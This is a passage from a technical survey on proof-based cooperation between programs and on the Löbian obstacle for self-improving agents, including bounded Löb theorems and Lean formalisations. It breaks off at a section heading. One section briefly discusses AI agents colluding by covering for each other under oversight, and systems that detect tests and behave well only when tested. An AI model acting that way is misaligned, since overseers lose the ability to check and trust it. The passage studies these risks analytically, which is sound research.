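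CIMCIC's rule uses a conditional about its own action, like those that led to spurious proofs for the agents that choose between $5 and $10, but here the conditional doesn't cause that problem. If PA proved that CIMCIC defects, the conditional would be trivially provable and CIMCIC would cooperate, contradicting what PA had proved. So if PA is sound, it doesn't prove that CIMCIC defects.

A short argument from Löb's theorem shows that FairBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Let f be "FairBot cooperates" and g be "the ε-grounded program cooperates, whatever its random numbers are", and write □g for "PA proves g". FairBot cooperates if PA proves g, so □g → f. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so f → g. PA can therefore prove □g → g, and by Löb's theorem it proves g. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates, and the ε-grounded program cooperates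 too.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but the ε-grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld's version therefore requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects, and its opponent cooperates only with probability ε.

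Under that condition, and with ε small enough, any two of the four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. CliqueBot defects against all four because their code differs from its own, and they defect in response, apart from occasional random cooperation. So a player who submits one of the four needs to know only that the other player has also submitted one of them, not which one.

### Learned policies

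Modern AI systems are seldom short programs that are easy to prove things about. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace programs with numbers that the players adjust by learning. In their simplest model, each of two players has one parameter, and player 1 cooperates with probability σ(θ₁ + γθ₂). The function σ turns any number into a probability, and γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. When γ = 0, neither player's parameter affects the other's behaviour.

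Each player repeatedly shifts its parameter in the direction that raises its own payoff. If the players start near θ₁ = θ₂ = 0, learning moves them towards cooperation when γ is above a threshold and towards defection when it is below. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2. A player that raises its parameter loses 1 point per unit of increase in its own probability of cooperating, but the other player's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much, which gains the first player 2 points per unit.

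But γ is part of the game in this model, so the players don't choose to respond to each other. In a version with a small neural network, the response can be learned. Training led to cooperation when the initial response to the other player was strong enough, but not reliably when it was zero. So even when conditional cooperation is possible, selfish learning may not lead to it.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still gives agents access to each other's source code, but uses a language model instead of a proof search to interpret it. The model reads the opponent's policy as code, writes a policy in response, and revises it based on the payoffs and whether the code runs. The method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner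 with being the first to use language models as approximate interpreters in program games. A language model can interpret code that no proof search could handle, but it can also misinterpret code, so a policy that relies on it loses FairBot's guarantee against exploitation.

### A toy problem in an unfashionable logic

In an online discussion, Jacob Steinhardt objected that MIRI had invented this form of decision theory and that no one else used or studied it, so new theorems about it were bound to come easily. Christiano, who worked on the original results, agreed that modal agents were a toy problem on which one should expect quick progress. But Christiano thought that if the work ended with a nice theorem, it would not look too unusual as theoretical computer science, apart from its use of mathematical logic, which was out of fashion.

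The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* has since published Critch's *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), which proves that programs with limited resources can cooperate in this way. Levine reports that researchers have also formalised proof-based program games in the proof assistant Lean, where their software can automatically prove that two given programs cooperate. This work answers Steinhardt's complaint that nobody else studies the subject, but not the worry that it is a toy problem. Barasz and colleagues themselves called the setting artificial because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require intractably long computations.

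## Cooperation when proofs must be short

An unlimited proof search may never end, so a version of FairBot that can actually run considers only proofs up to some length k. The number of such proofs is finite but grows exponentially with k.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs with such a limit, and also have in mind institutions such as companies that can read each other's bylaws. Two of the programs are mirror images of each other:

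- DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if some proof of at most k symbols shows that its opponent cooperates with it. Otherwise it defects.
- CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if some proof of at most k symbols shows that its opponent defects against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

DupocBot(k) is FairBot limited to proofs of at most k symbols. One might expect it to defect against its own copy, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates. Such a proof seems to require a proof that such a proof exists, and so on, which would never fit into k symbols.

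Löb's theorem removes this worry for FairBot, but its proof does not account for the length of proofs. The arithmetical sentence □ₖφ states that φ has a proof of at most k symbols. The argument for Löb's theorem turns a k-symbol proof of a self-referring sentence into a proof of φ with more than k symbols, which the hypothesis □ₖφ → φ does not cover.

### A bounded version of Löb's theorem

Critch (2016) solved the problem by treating a family of sentences at once. Let S be a proof system and φ[k] a formula about a number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". Suppose S proves, for every k above some k₁, that □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]. Then, for every k above some k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols.

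The theorem makes four assumptions about S:

- S can express every computable function, as any extension of PA can.
- S can write the number k with about log k symbols, as binary notation does.
- S can abbreviate long expressions.
- If a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, S can prove this fact with a number of symbols proportional to ℓ, and S can also prove that this always works.

A family helps because a single proof of fixed length can cover every k. Adapting that proof to one value of k takes only about log k symbols, most of them to write k down. The self-referring sentence can therefore use a length limit on proofs, m, that is much smaller than k, say (log k)². Let V(m) be the number of symbols S needs to verify a proof of m symbols. Below, "about log k" allows for a constant factor, and S can prove each line for all large enough k.

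1. ψ[k] ↔ (□ₘψ[k] → φ[k]), by the diagonal lemma. For a particular k, this costs about log k symbols.
2. Suppose ψ[k] has a proof of at most m symbols. Combining it with line 1 gives a proof of □ₘψ[k] → φ[k], which costs m symbols plus about log k.
3. S can verify the supposed proof of ψ[k], so □ₘψ[k] has a proof of at most V(m) symbols.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give a proof of φ[k], at a total cost of m + V(m) plus about log k.
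5. For large k this total is less than k, so □ₘψ[k] → □ₖφ[k].
6. □ₘψ[k] → φ[k], from line 5 and the hypothesis of the theorem.
7. ψ[k], because line 6 is the right-hand side of line 1. One proof of fixed length covers every large k.
8. Each ψ[k] therefore has a proof of about log k symbols. This is less than m for large k, so □ₘψ[k].
9. φ[k], from lines 6 and 8. For each k this also costs about log k symbols, which is less than k.

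The theorem applies to DupocBot. If "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy" has a proof of at most k symbols, DupocBot(k) finds it and cooperates. S can prove this implication from the program's code, so by the theorem the two copies cooperate for large k.

Programs written by different people can cooperate in the same way. Let φ[k] say that both programs cooperate. For large k, a proof of φ[k] with k/2 symbols can be extended, for each program, to a proof of at most k symbols that it cooperates. So S proves that if φ[k] has a proof of k/2 symbols, both programs cooperate. The argument still works because Critch allows proof budgets other than k, such as k/2.

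### What had to be repaired

In July 2026, Levine asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to audit a list of open problems. While checking one of them, Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on 28 July.

The theorem needs a condition that Levine calls "internal domination", which presumably means that S itself must prove that the budgets exceed the proof lengths needed in lines 5 and 8. If the inequalities are true but S cannot prove them, S cannot carry out the argument.

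The theorem requires S to prove that the budget n keeps growing with k, and it is not enough for this to be true. For example, let φ[k] be the sentence "no proof of at most k symbols ends in a contradiction", and let n be k if φ[k] is true and 0 if it is false. S is consistent, so n always equals k. S proves □ₙφ[k] → φ[k], because if φ[k] were false, n would be 0, and no proof has 0 symbols. If the theorem applied here, S would prove φ[k] for every large k and hence its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. The theorem doesn't apply, because S cannot prove that n keeps growing.

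DupocBot's cooperation survives the correction. Its budget is simply k, and PA can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k.

### Exchanging cooperation and defection

The match between DupocBot and CupodBot is harder to analyze. Without length limits, the level-by-level method gives the answer quickly. Let p be "DupocBot cooperates" and q be "CupodBot cooperates", so that p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□¬p. From level 1 on, p is false and q is true, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Critch and colleagues listed the match with a length limit as an open problem.

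In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Colomban Duclaux and colleagues solved it for a particular choice of S. Their system is PA with two extra constants, for the moves "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom stating that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which.

Exchanging the two constants throughout any proof in S gives another proof with the same number of symbols, because the rules of logic still apply, the axioms of PA don't contain the constants, and S includes the extra axiom in both orders.

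DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each bot into the other, and it turns the statement DupocBot tries to prove into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, so DupocBot would have found a proof of a false statement. S is sound, so both searches fail. DupocBot therefore defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is.

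S refers to programs by their code numbers, and exchanging the two constants would leave an ordinary numeral unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build the programs' names out of the constants, so that the exchange turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. The argument depends on this symmetry being exact. If one move took one more symbol to write than the other, the argument would not rule out one search narrowly succeeding while the other narrowly failed.

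The same exchange settles how CupodBot plays against itself. Since two copies of DupocBot cooperate for large k, two copies of CupodBot defect.

### A program that always defects

DIMCID, another program from Critch and colleagues, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. This sounds right, since CooperateBot cooperates whatever DIMCID does.

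Duclaux and colleagues proved that DIMCID defects against every program once k is large enough. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "its opponent defects". DIMCID tries to prove the conditional ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q.

1. A proof of p gives a proof of p ∨ q, with a few more symbols.
2. DIMCID then finds a proof of its conditional and defects, so p is true.
3. S can verify this reasoning, so the bounded Löb theorem gives p for large k.

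The argument does not depend on the opponent. DIMCID defects because it finds a proof of the conditional, and the conditional is true against CooperateBot only because DIMCID defects. The proof is spurious, like the one that made an agent take $5 instead of $10.

The result also settles another of the open problems. DupocBot defects against DIMCID, because no sound system can prove that DIMCID cooperates.

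### When a move depends on a failed search

If S is sound, a search for a proof in S of a false sentence fails. But another program may have to prove, within its own budget, that the search fails. Three statements are easy to confuse: that φ has no proof of at most k symbols, that its negation has one, and that S can prove that φ has none. Either of the last two implies the first, but the converse can fail if the proofs must be short.

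Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A successful search would have proved something false, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. This fact has no proof of k symbols or fewer. A proof that a search fails can thus be longer than any proof the search considers.

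This affects ordinary matches too. CupodTrollBot defects if it proves that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot(k), and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot, since DupocBot is not CupodBot. DupocBot should cooperate in return, but it must first prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot's search of the same length fails. Both programs cooperate if such a proof exists; otherwise, DupocBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

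The question reduces to one about consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols in S ends in a contradiction". A contradiction implies everything, so if S had a proof of one with slightly fewer than k symbols, CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. A proof that the search fails is therefore nearly a proof of Con(n) for some n just below k. If DupocBot finds the proof it needs within k symbols, then S proves Con(n) in only slightly more than k symbols.

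Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, including each program's pairing with its own copy. The other nine outcomes depend on whether proofs of this kind are short enough. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Duclaux and colleagues also reduced its match with CupodBot to two questions about whether such proofs are short enough. Depending on the answers, both programs cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot cooperates.

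The uncertainty is worse for PrudentBot. The unbounded version cooperates with FairBot only because it can use PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues' bounded version uses S and the budget k for both of its searches. It cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copy if the required proofs fit within k, and defects against both if they don't.

### How long consistency proofs have to be

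For any given n, S can prove Con(n) by checking every proof of at most n symbols, but the length of this proof is exponential in n. Harvey Friedman (in unpublished work from 1979) and Pavel Pudlák (in 1986) showed that the shortest proof has at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. Pudlák also showed that theories like PA have proofs of Con(n) of length polynomial in n. DupocBot needs a proof of only about n symbols. The lower bound doesn't rule this out if ε is less than 1, and Duclaux and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such a short proof exists.

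Pudlák's upper bound suggests that a designer might be able to restore cooperation by giving PrudentBot's second search, which checks how the opponent treats DefectBot, a polynomially larger budget than the first.

These questions belong to proof complexity, which studies how long the shortest proofs of a statement must be in a given system. The sentences Con(n) are harder to prove when they are about a stronger theory than the one used to prove them. Pudlák conjectured that for every consistent theory S with mechanically checkable axioms, there is another such theory T for which the shortest proofs of Con(n) in S grow faster than any polynomial in n.

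In 1989 Jan Krajíček and Pudlák showed that this conjecture is equivalent to the claim that no proof system for propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is optimal. An optimal system's proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. If the conjecture is true, NP differs from coNP, meaning that some problems have short proofs for every "yes" answer but not for every "no" answer. The question of how efficiently one agent can check another's reasoning therefore leads to central problems of complexity theory.

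Bounded arithmetic studies theories weaker than PA that allow induction only for formulas whose quantifiers have explicit bounds. The sentence □ₖφ has this form because it quantifies over finitely many candidate proofs. Samuel Buss's S¹₂ is one such theory. It corresponds closely to polynomial-time computation and still satisfies the derivability conditions, which makes it a natural setting for studying programs with limited budgets.

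### From a large enough k to an actual number

Critch's theorem shows that DupocBot cooperates with its copy for every large enough k, but it doesn't specify how large k must be. The work in the proof assistant Lean gives some idea of why finding that threshold is difficult. The formalisation in an earlier workshop paper, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* (2026), covered nine programs, and an automated pipeline reproved 40 of their 45 outcomes. According to Levine, that version used a specially designed proof calculus to prove the bounded Löb theorem.

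The later formalisation uses PA with the two constants and builds on Saitou and Noguchi's logic library. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Lean checks every proof, so a reader who trusts the library needs to examine only ten definitions to know what the theorems state.

About 96,000 of those lines concern the amount of work needed to verify a proof inside S. Critch assumed that this work is proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is a power of log k.

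But the resulting budget could be enormous. Even if we ignore all constant factors and let m be as small as log k, line 5 requires (log₂ k)¹⁶ to be less than k. Apart from values of k below about 2, this first happens at around k = 10³². No computer could write down a proof with that many symbols, let alone search through all proofs up to that length. The proof only guarantees cooperation for k at least this large, but cooperation may start at a much smaller k.

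Levine therefore asks for the least overhead in Löb's theorem. Given a k-symbol proof of □P → P, how many symbols can the shortest proof of P require, as a function of k and the length of P? In the usual proof of Löb's theorem, most of the overhead seems to come from verifying a proof that contains the k-symbol proof of the hypothesis, since the other steps depend mainly on the length of P. If verification takes polynomially many symbols, the overhead should be polynomial too, but a designer needs actual exponents and constants.

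Levine proposes starting with a specific system and finding an explicit k above which two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate. An even simpler start would be to implement proof search in a weak system for two given programs and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. One could then test whether this k grows polynomially with program length.

### Programs that know only part of each other's code

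So far each program has read its opponent's exact code. Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs that have less information. Their motivation is AI oversight, where agents may have to check or argue against each other. If the agents do better by covering for each other than by reporting each other, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma represents collusion.

A player received 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Players could choose among eight programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run their opponent on test cases.

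- TitForTatBot does whatever its opponent does against CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot.
- OBot cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move.

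With full access to the code, the game has equilibria with complete cooperation, equilibria with complete defection, and one in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. Every fully cooperative equilibrium uses DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. In simulations where more successful programs become more common, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. Adding two "troll" programs, one of which defects only against DupocBot's exact code, reduced that share to 97.5%. These figures assume that the disputed proofs are too long to find. When the proofs were short enough to find, 95.9% of populations of the original eight programs reached full cooperation.

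In the experiment with less information, each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent might be. It works out how it would act against each one, and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which measures the program's caution. DupocBot loses its guarantee against exploitation, because it may prove that all the likely opponents cooperate and still face an unlikely one that doesn't.

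Duclaux and colleagues generated the probabilities in two ways, both of which give higher probability to programs similar to the actual opponent. For the behavioural signals, two programs are similar if they make the same moves against most of the eight. For the syntactic signals, similarity depends on the structure of their code. Transparency is the average fraction of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. It is 0 if the signal is uninformative and 1 if it identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a transparency of 1/3 means that the signal removes one bit on average.

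At each level of caution, full cooperation becomes an equilibrium once transparency reaches a certain threshold.

| Caution α | Threshold, behavioural signals | Threshold, syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, with behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. Below the thresholds, populations almost always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where populations cycle among several programs and both players cooperate about a fifth of the time.

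These jumps are sharp partly because, in the model, a program changes its move only when a total probability crosses α, so payoffs cannot change gradually as transparency rises. Whether there is a single threshold depends on the open question about proof length. If the disputed proofs are short enough, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

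Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about partial information that doesn't depend on the choice of eight programs. It assumes that each player can always swap its program for one that makes a different move but looks the same to the opponent. Neither program can then reward or punish the other player's actual move. If neither player randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are therefore those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an AI system from outside has the same problem if the system can tell tests from real use, because it can then behave well in every test and differently afterwards.

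## Agents that must trust a successor's reasoning

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* describes a computer that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and a utility function such as expected future reward. It tests pairs of rewriting code and a proof. Once it finds a proof that running the rewriting code now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is, the machine runs that code, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

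Leaving the program as it is means continuing to search, which might turn up a better rewrite later. A proof that rewriting now is better therefore also shows that it isn't worth waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite is globally optimal, relative to what can be proved from the axioms.

The machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because humans can't do much without a proof either. But the improvements it must ignore include some that look obviously safe to a human, such as a rewrite that leaves the machine's proof system unchanged.

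### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described the problem in 2013. Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T that contains PA, and takes an action b only if T proves b → G, where G states that the agent achieves its goal. The agent is considering building a successor that searches faster but follows the same rule with the same T. It would have little need for the successor if it could list the successor's actions in advance. It can't, so it needs a general argument that whatever the successor does will make G true. Below, □ means provability in T.

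1. Suppose the successor takes action b.
2. The successor acts only on proofs, and T can verify this from its code, so □(b → G).
3. If b → G is true, then G follows, because the successor takes b.
4. Getting from □(b → G) to b → G requires □(b → G) → (b → G), an instance of the reflection principle for T.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves this instance only if it already proves b → G.

The agent can therefore approve the successor by this argument only if it has already proved that each action the successor might take achieves the goal G. If the missing instances were added to T as axioms, T would prove that every possible action, including disastrous ones, achieves G, and the agent would approve anything.

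Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes several forms of the problem. Suppose a machine is allowed to act once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant that uses the same proof system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine learns only that A is provable (□A), so it has to check the assistant's proof line by line, although it knows how the check will turn out. A machine can also have trouble trusting itself, because it may have a short proof that A is provable when the proof of A is too long to write out.

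Designers could handle both cases by letting the machine act on □A as well as on A. But the machine might prove A ∨ □A without being able to prove either part. Or acting might require the general statement "A(n) for every n" when the machine can prove only that every instance has a proof.

No consistent theory T of this kind can always infer a general statement from "every instance has a proof". Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T proves that every instance of A(n) is provable in T, because if n codes no such proof, a calculation shows this, and if n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then infer that A(n) holds for all n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

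The machine also cannot ignore the word "provable". PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Deleting "PA proves" from both halves leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### The procrastination paradox

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, shows how an agent that simply trusts itself can go wrong, which makes Löb's theorem more than a technicality.

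The agent has a fallback action and a component called the suggester, which is not fully trusted. The suggester proposes another action along with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback if there is no valid one.

Suppose the agent's only goal is that a button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. Pressing is the fallback and has utility 1. If the agent does nothing, it runs the same code at the next step and faces the same choice. Suppose also that T contains its own reflection principle.

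1. At the next step, the agent will either press the button or do nothing.
2. If it presses the button, the utility is 1.
3. If it does nothing, it will have found a proof in T that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing. By the reflection principle this is true, so the utility is again 1.
4. Doing nothing now therefore has utility 1, the same as pressing.

Because this argument is a proof in T, the suggester can offer it, and the agent then does nothing. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

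A theory that contains its own reflection principle is inconsistent, so the formal version's bad decision is unsurprising. But the informal reasoning requires only that the agent sufficiently trust the next version's reasoning, whatever form it takes. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Christiano and others, which uses probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, has almost the same paradox.

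If T is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the third line fails because ZFC does not prove its own reflection principle, so the agent presses the button. The obstacle that prevents safe rewrites also prevents procrastination, and a good solution has to allow the rewrites without bringing back the paradox.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Gödel machine faces the same obstacle, since it is nearly a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain as it is. It can't justify a rewrite into another machine that uses the same theory. It also can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than leaving itself alone, because it can't rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine would accept proofs of anything, so it might happen to accept one recommending the best possible policy.

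### Chains of weaker theories

The simplest solution is for each successor to use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent is using T₀ and can't justify another in this way. The limit applies even if every rewrite is trivial, and later agents can prove less than earlier ones.

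Alan Turing studied this kind of construction in the other direction in 1939. The stage Tω combines all the finite stages, Tω₊₁ adds the reflection principle for Tω, and the construction continues through the ordinals that programs can describe. Ordinals extend the counting numbers beyond the finite, and they are well-founded, meaning that every descending sequence of them ends.

Turing showed that every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this mechanical check" has a proof at some stage. In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved the same for all true sentences of arithmetic, using a stronger reflection principle. Many programs describe the same ordinal, however, and the theory at a stage depends on which program one picks. Picking one whose theory proves a given sentence can require already knowing that the sentence is true, so these results don't provide a method for discovering truths.

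Starting at a larger ordinal gives an agent more freedom. An agent that uses Tω can choose any finite stage for its successor, so its designer does not have to fix the number of rewrites in advance. The number of rewrites is still finite, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed another approach, which they called parametric polymorphism. It leaves the length of the chain unspecified. T is PA with a constant κ, which stands for an unknown natural number, and an axiom for each sentence φ(κ):

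□φ(κ) → (κ > 0 → φ(κ − 1)).

This is a qualified kind of self-trust. If T proves a statement about κ, and κ is positive, then the statement holds for κ − 1. The axioms are true for every value of κ, by induction. They are trivially true when κ = 0. If all of T's theorems hold when κ = n, then the axioms are true when κ = n + 1, and so are the theorems.

In one version, the goal is that nothing bad happens for the next κ steps. The agent checks that building its successor, which takes one step, is safe. The successor will act only on a proof in T that the κ steps after that are safe. If κ is positive, the axiom guarantees that the first κ − 1 of those steps are safe, which makes κ safe steps including the building step. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve a successor with exactly the same rule, and since theorems of T hold for every κ, nothing bad ever happens.

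The same rule prevents procrastination. If the goal is for the button to be pressed within κ steps after the current one, an agent that waits fails when κ = 0, and T can't prove that κ isn't 0. So the agent presses the button now. But it also couldn't approve a successor whose job is to press a button that the agent itself can't reach. This kind of trust works for avoiding a bad event but not for making a good one happen later.

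### Theories that descend forever

Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves the full reflection principle for the next. The definition is circular, since each theory refers to the one after it, but Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence satisfies it, as Stiennon reports in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

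These theories are consistent but not sound, which can lead agents to procrastinate. If each agent trusts the next one's theory and has time to prove that a later agent will press a button, they all wait and nobody presses it, even though T₀ proves that someone will.

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* presents such a sequence, which came out of work with Christiano. Each theory Tₙ is PA plus the axiom that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. For any particular n, PA can check the condition by calculation. So if ZFC is consistent, each theory proves that the next is consistent. PA can't prove the condition for all n, because that would mean proving that ZFC is consistent.

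The proof that these theories are consistent uses Gödel's second theorem:

1. Working in ZFC, suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. The condition in Tₙ's axiom is then false, so the axiom adds nothing, and Tₙ proves the same theorems as PA.
2. Tₙ₋₁ is therefore equivalent to PA plus the consistency of PA. Each earlier theory adds another consistency statement, down to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
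3. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.
4. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would then prove its own consistency. That is impossible if ZFC is consistent.
5. If some Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove this by calculation while also proving that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. So if T₀ is consistent, all the theories are.

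They are sound as well, because the only axiom that each adds to PA is true.

Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is enough for some goals. Logicians call a sentence Π₁ if it states that all numbers pass some mechanical check. A false Π₁ sentence has a counterexample that is provable in PA, so a consistent theory containing PA never proves a false Π₁ sentence. In a computable world, "the agent never destroys the world" is Π₁, because one can check each moment by calculation. Agents with goals like this can go on approving successors forever. Their theories lose some theorems along the way, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of strength, because ordinals cannot decrease forever.

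Fallenstein and Soares extend this to agents that maximise a discounted sum of utilities. Discounting limits how much the utilities after a given time can contribute to the sum. Under suitable computability assumptions, a comparison of two actions is then a claim about all finite time horizons, which is again Π₁.

Logicians already knew about such sequences. According to *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025), Haim Gaifman asked whether a computable one exists, and Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay found that it does. They also found that, for any computable sequence of consistent theories extending PA, PA can't prove that every theory in the sequence proves the consistency of the next. A designer who reasons in PA can therefore check individual links in the chain but can't prove that all of them hold.

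Agents with more complicated goals need more than consistency. A theory is 1-consistent if it stays consistent when we add any true Π₁ sentence, which makes it reliable about claims such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A theory is 2-consistent if it stays consistent when we add any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this check", which makes it also reliable about claims such as "every component eventually and permanently stops changing".

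Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that there is a computable sequence of theories, each of which is 1-consistent and proves that the next is too. 1-consistency covers the goal of getting a button pressed, but the sequence doesn't bring back the paradox for agents with a time limit on proof search. The first theory, T₀, is 1-consistent, so if it proves that some agent will press the button, some agent will. Some agent must therefore fail to find a proof in time and press it.

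For 2-consistency they proved that no such sequence exists. Roughly, suppose there is one.

1. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent.
2. It is true that every theory from T₁ on proves the 2-consistency of the next. This has the form "for every theory there is a proof", so T₀, being 2-consistent, is consistent with it.
3. T₀ is therefore consistent with the claim that a sequence of this kind exists, namely the one that starts at T₁.
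4. T₀ contains a weak base theory, so the base theory is also consistent with the claim.
5. This reasoning can take place in the base theory plus the claim, which therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent, so no such sequence exists.

Łełyk and Walsh studied sequences that no program can list. With an oracle for the halting problem, whether a sequence for 2-consistency exists depends on how one describes it. One exists if a formula lists the axioms of each theory directly. None exists if the formula instead names a program for each theory and each theory has to use that formula to identify the next. These results matter less for real agents, since they have to compute their successors' code.

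### Machines that know their own code

An agent that reads its own source code knows which program it is. Logicians have studied how much such a machine can also know about whether it is right. They model a machine as a program that lists sentences. The machine counts as knowing each sentence it lists, and it is truthful if all of them are true.

*Well-foundedness of machine knowers* (Alexander, 2011) shows that a truthful machine with basic reasoning and arithmetic can know that it is truthful or know its own code, but not both. This is the Löbian obstacle again. A machine that knew both would know, for every sentence φ, that if its program lists φ then φ is true. Because it knows its own code, "the program lists φ" works like a provability predicate, so by Löb's theorem the machine would know every φ, including false ones.

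Each half is possible separately. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) uses a form of self-reference to construct a machine that knows its own code. For every number e, we can write axioms stating that the machine knows exactly what program e lists, and we can write a program that lists the consequences of those axioms. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets programs refer to their own code, supplies an e for which program e itself lists the consequences of the axioms for e.

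Timothy Carlson proved in 2000 that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, without knowing which one. This confirmed that a thesis of William Reinhardt's is consistent. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), the proof required a careful analysis of ordinal arithmetic because the machine has to know its own truthfulness in a strong sense. Carlson's result doesn't help an agent that can look up its own source code.

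Alexander also considered infinite sequences of truthful machines in which each machine knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. No such sequence exists if the machines can reason about computable ordinals. Fallenstein's sequence doesn't conflict with this, because each theory in it proves only that the next is consistent.

### A logic without the step from provable to true

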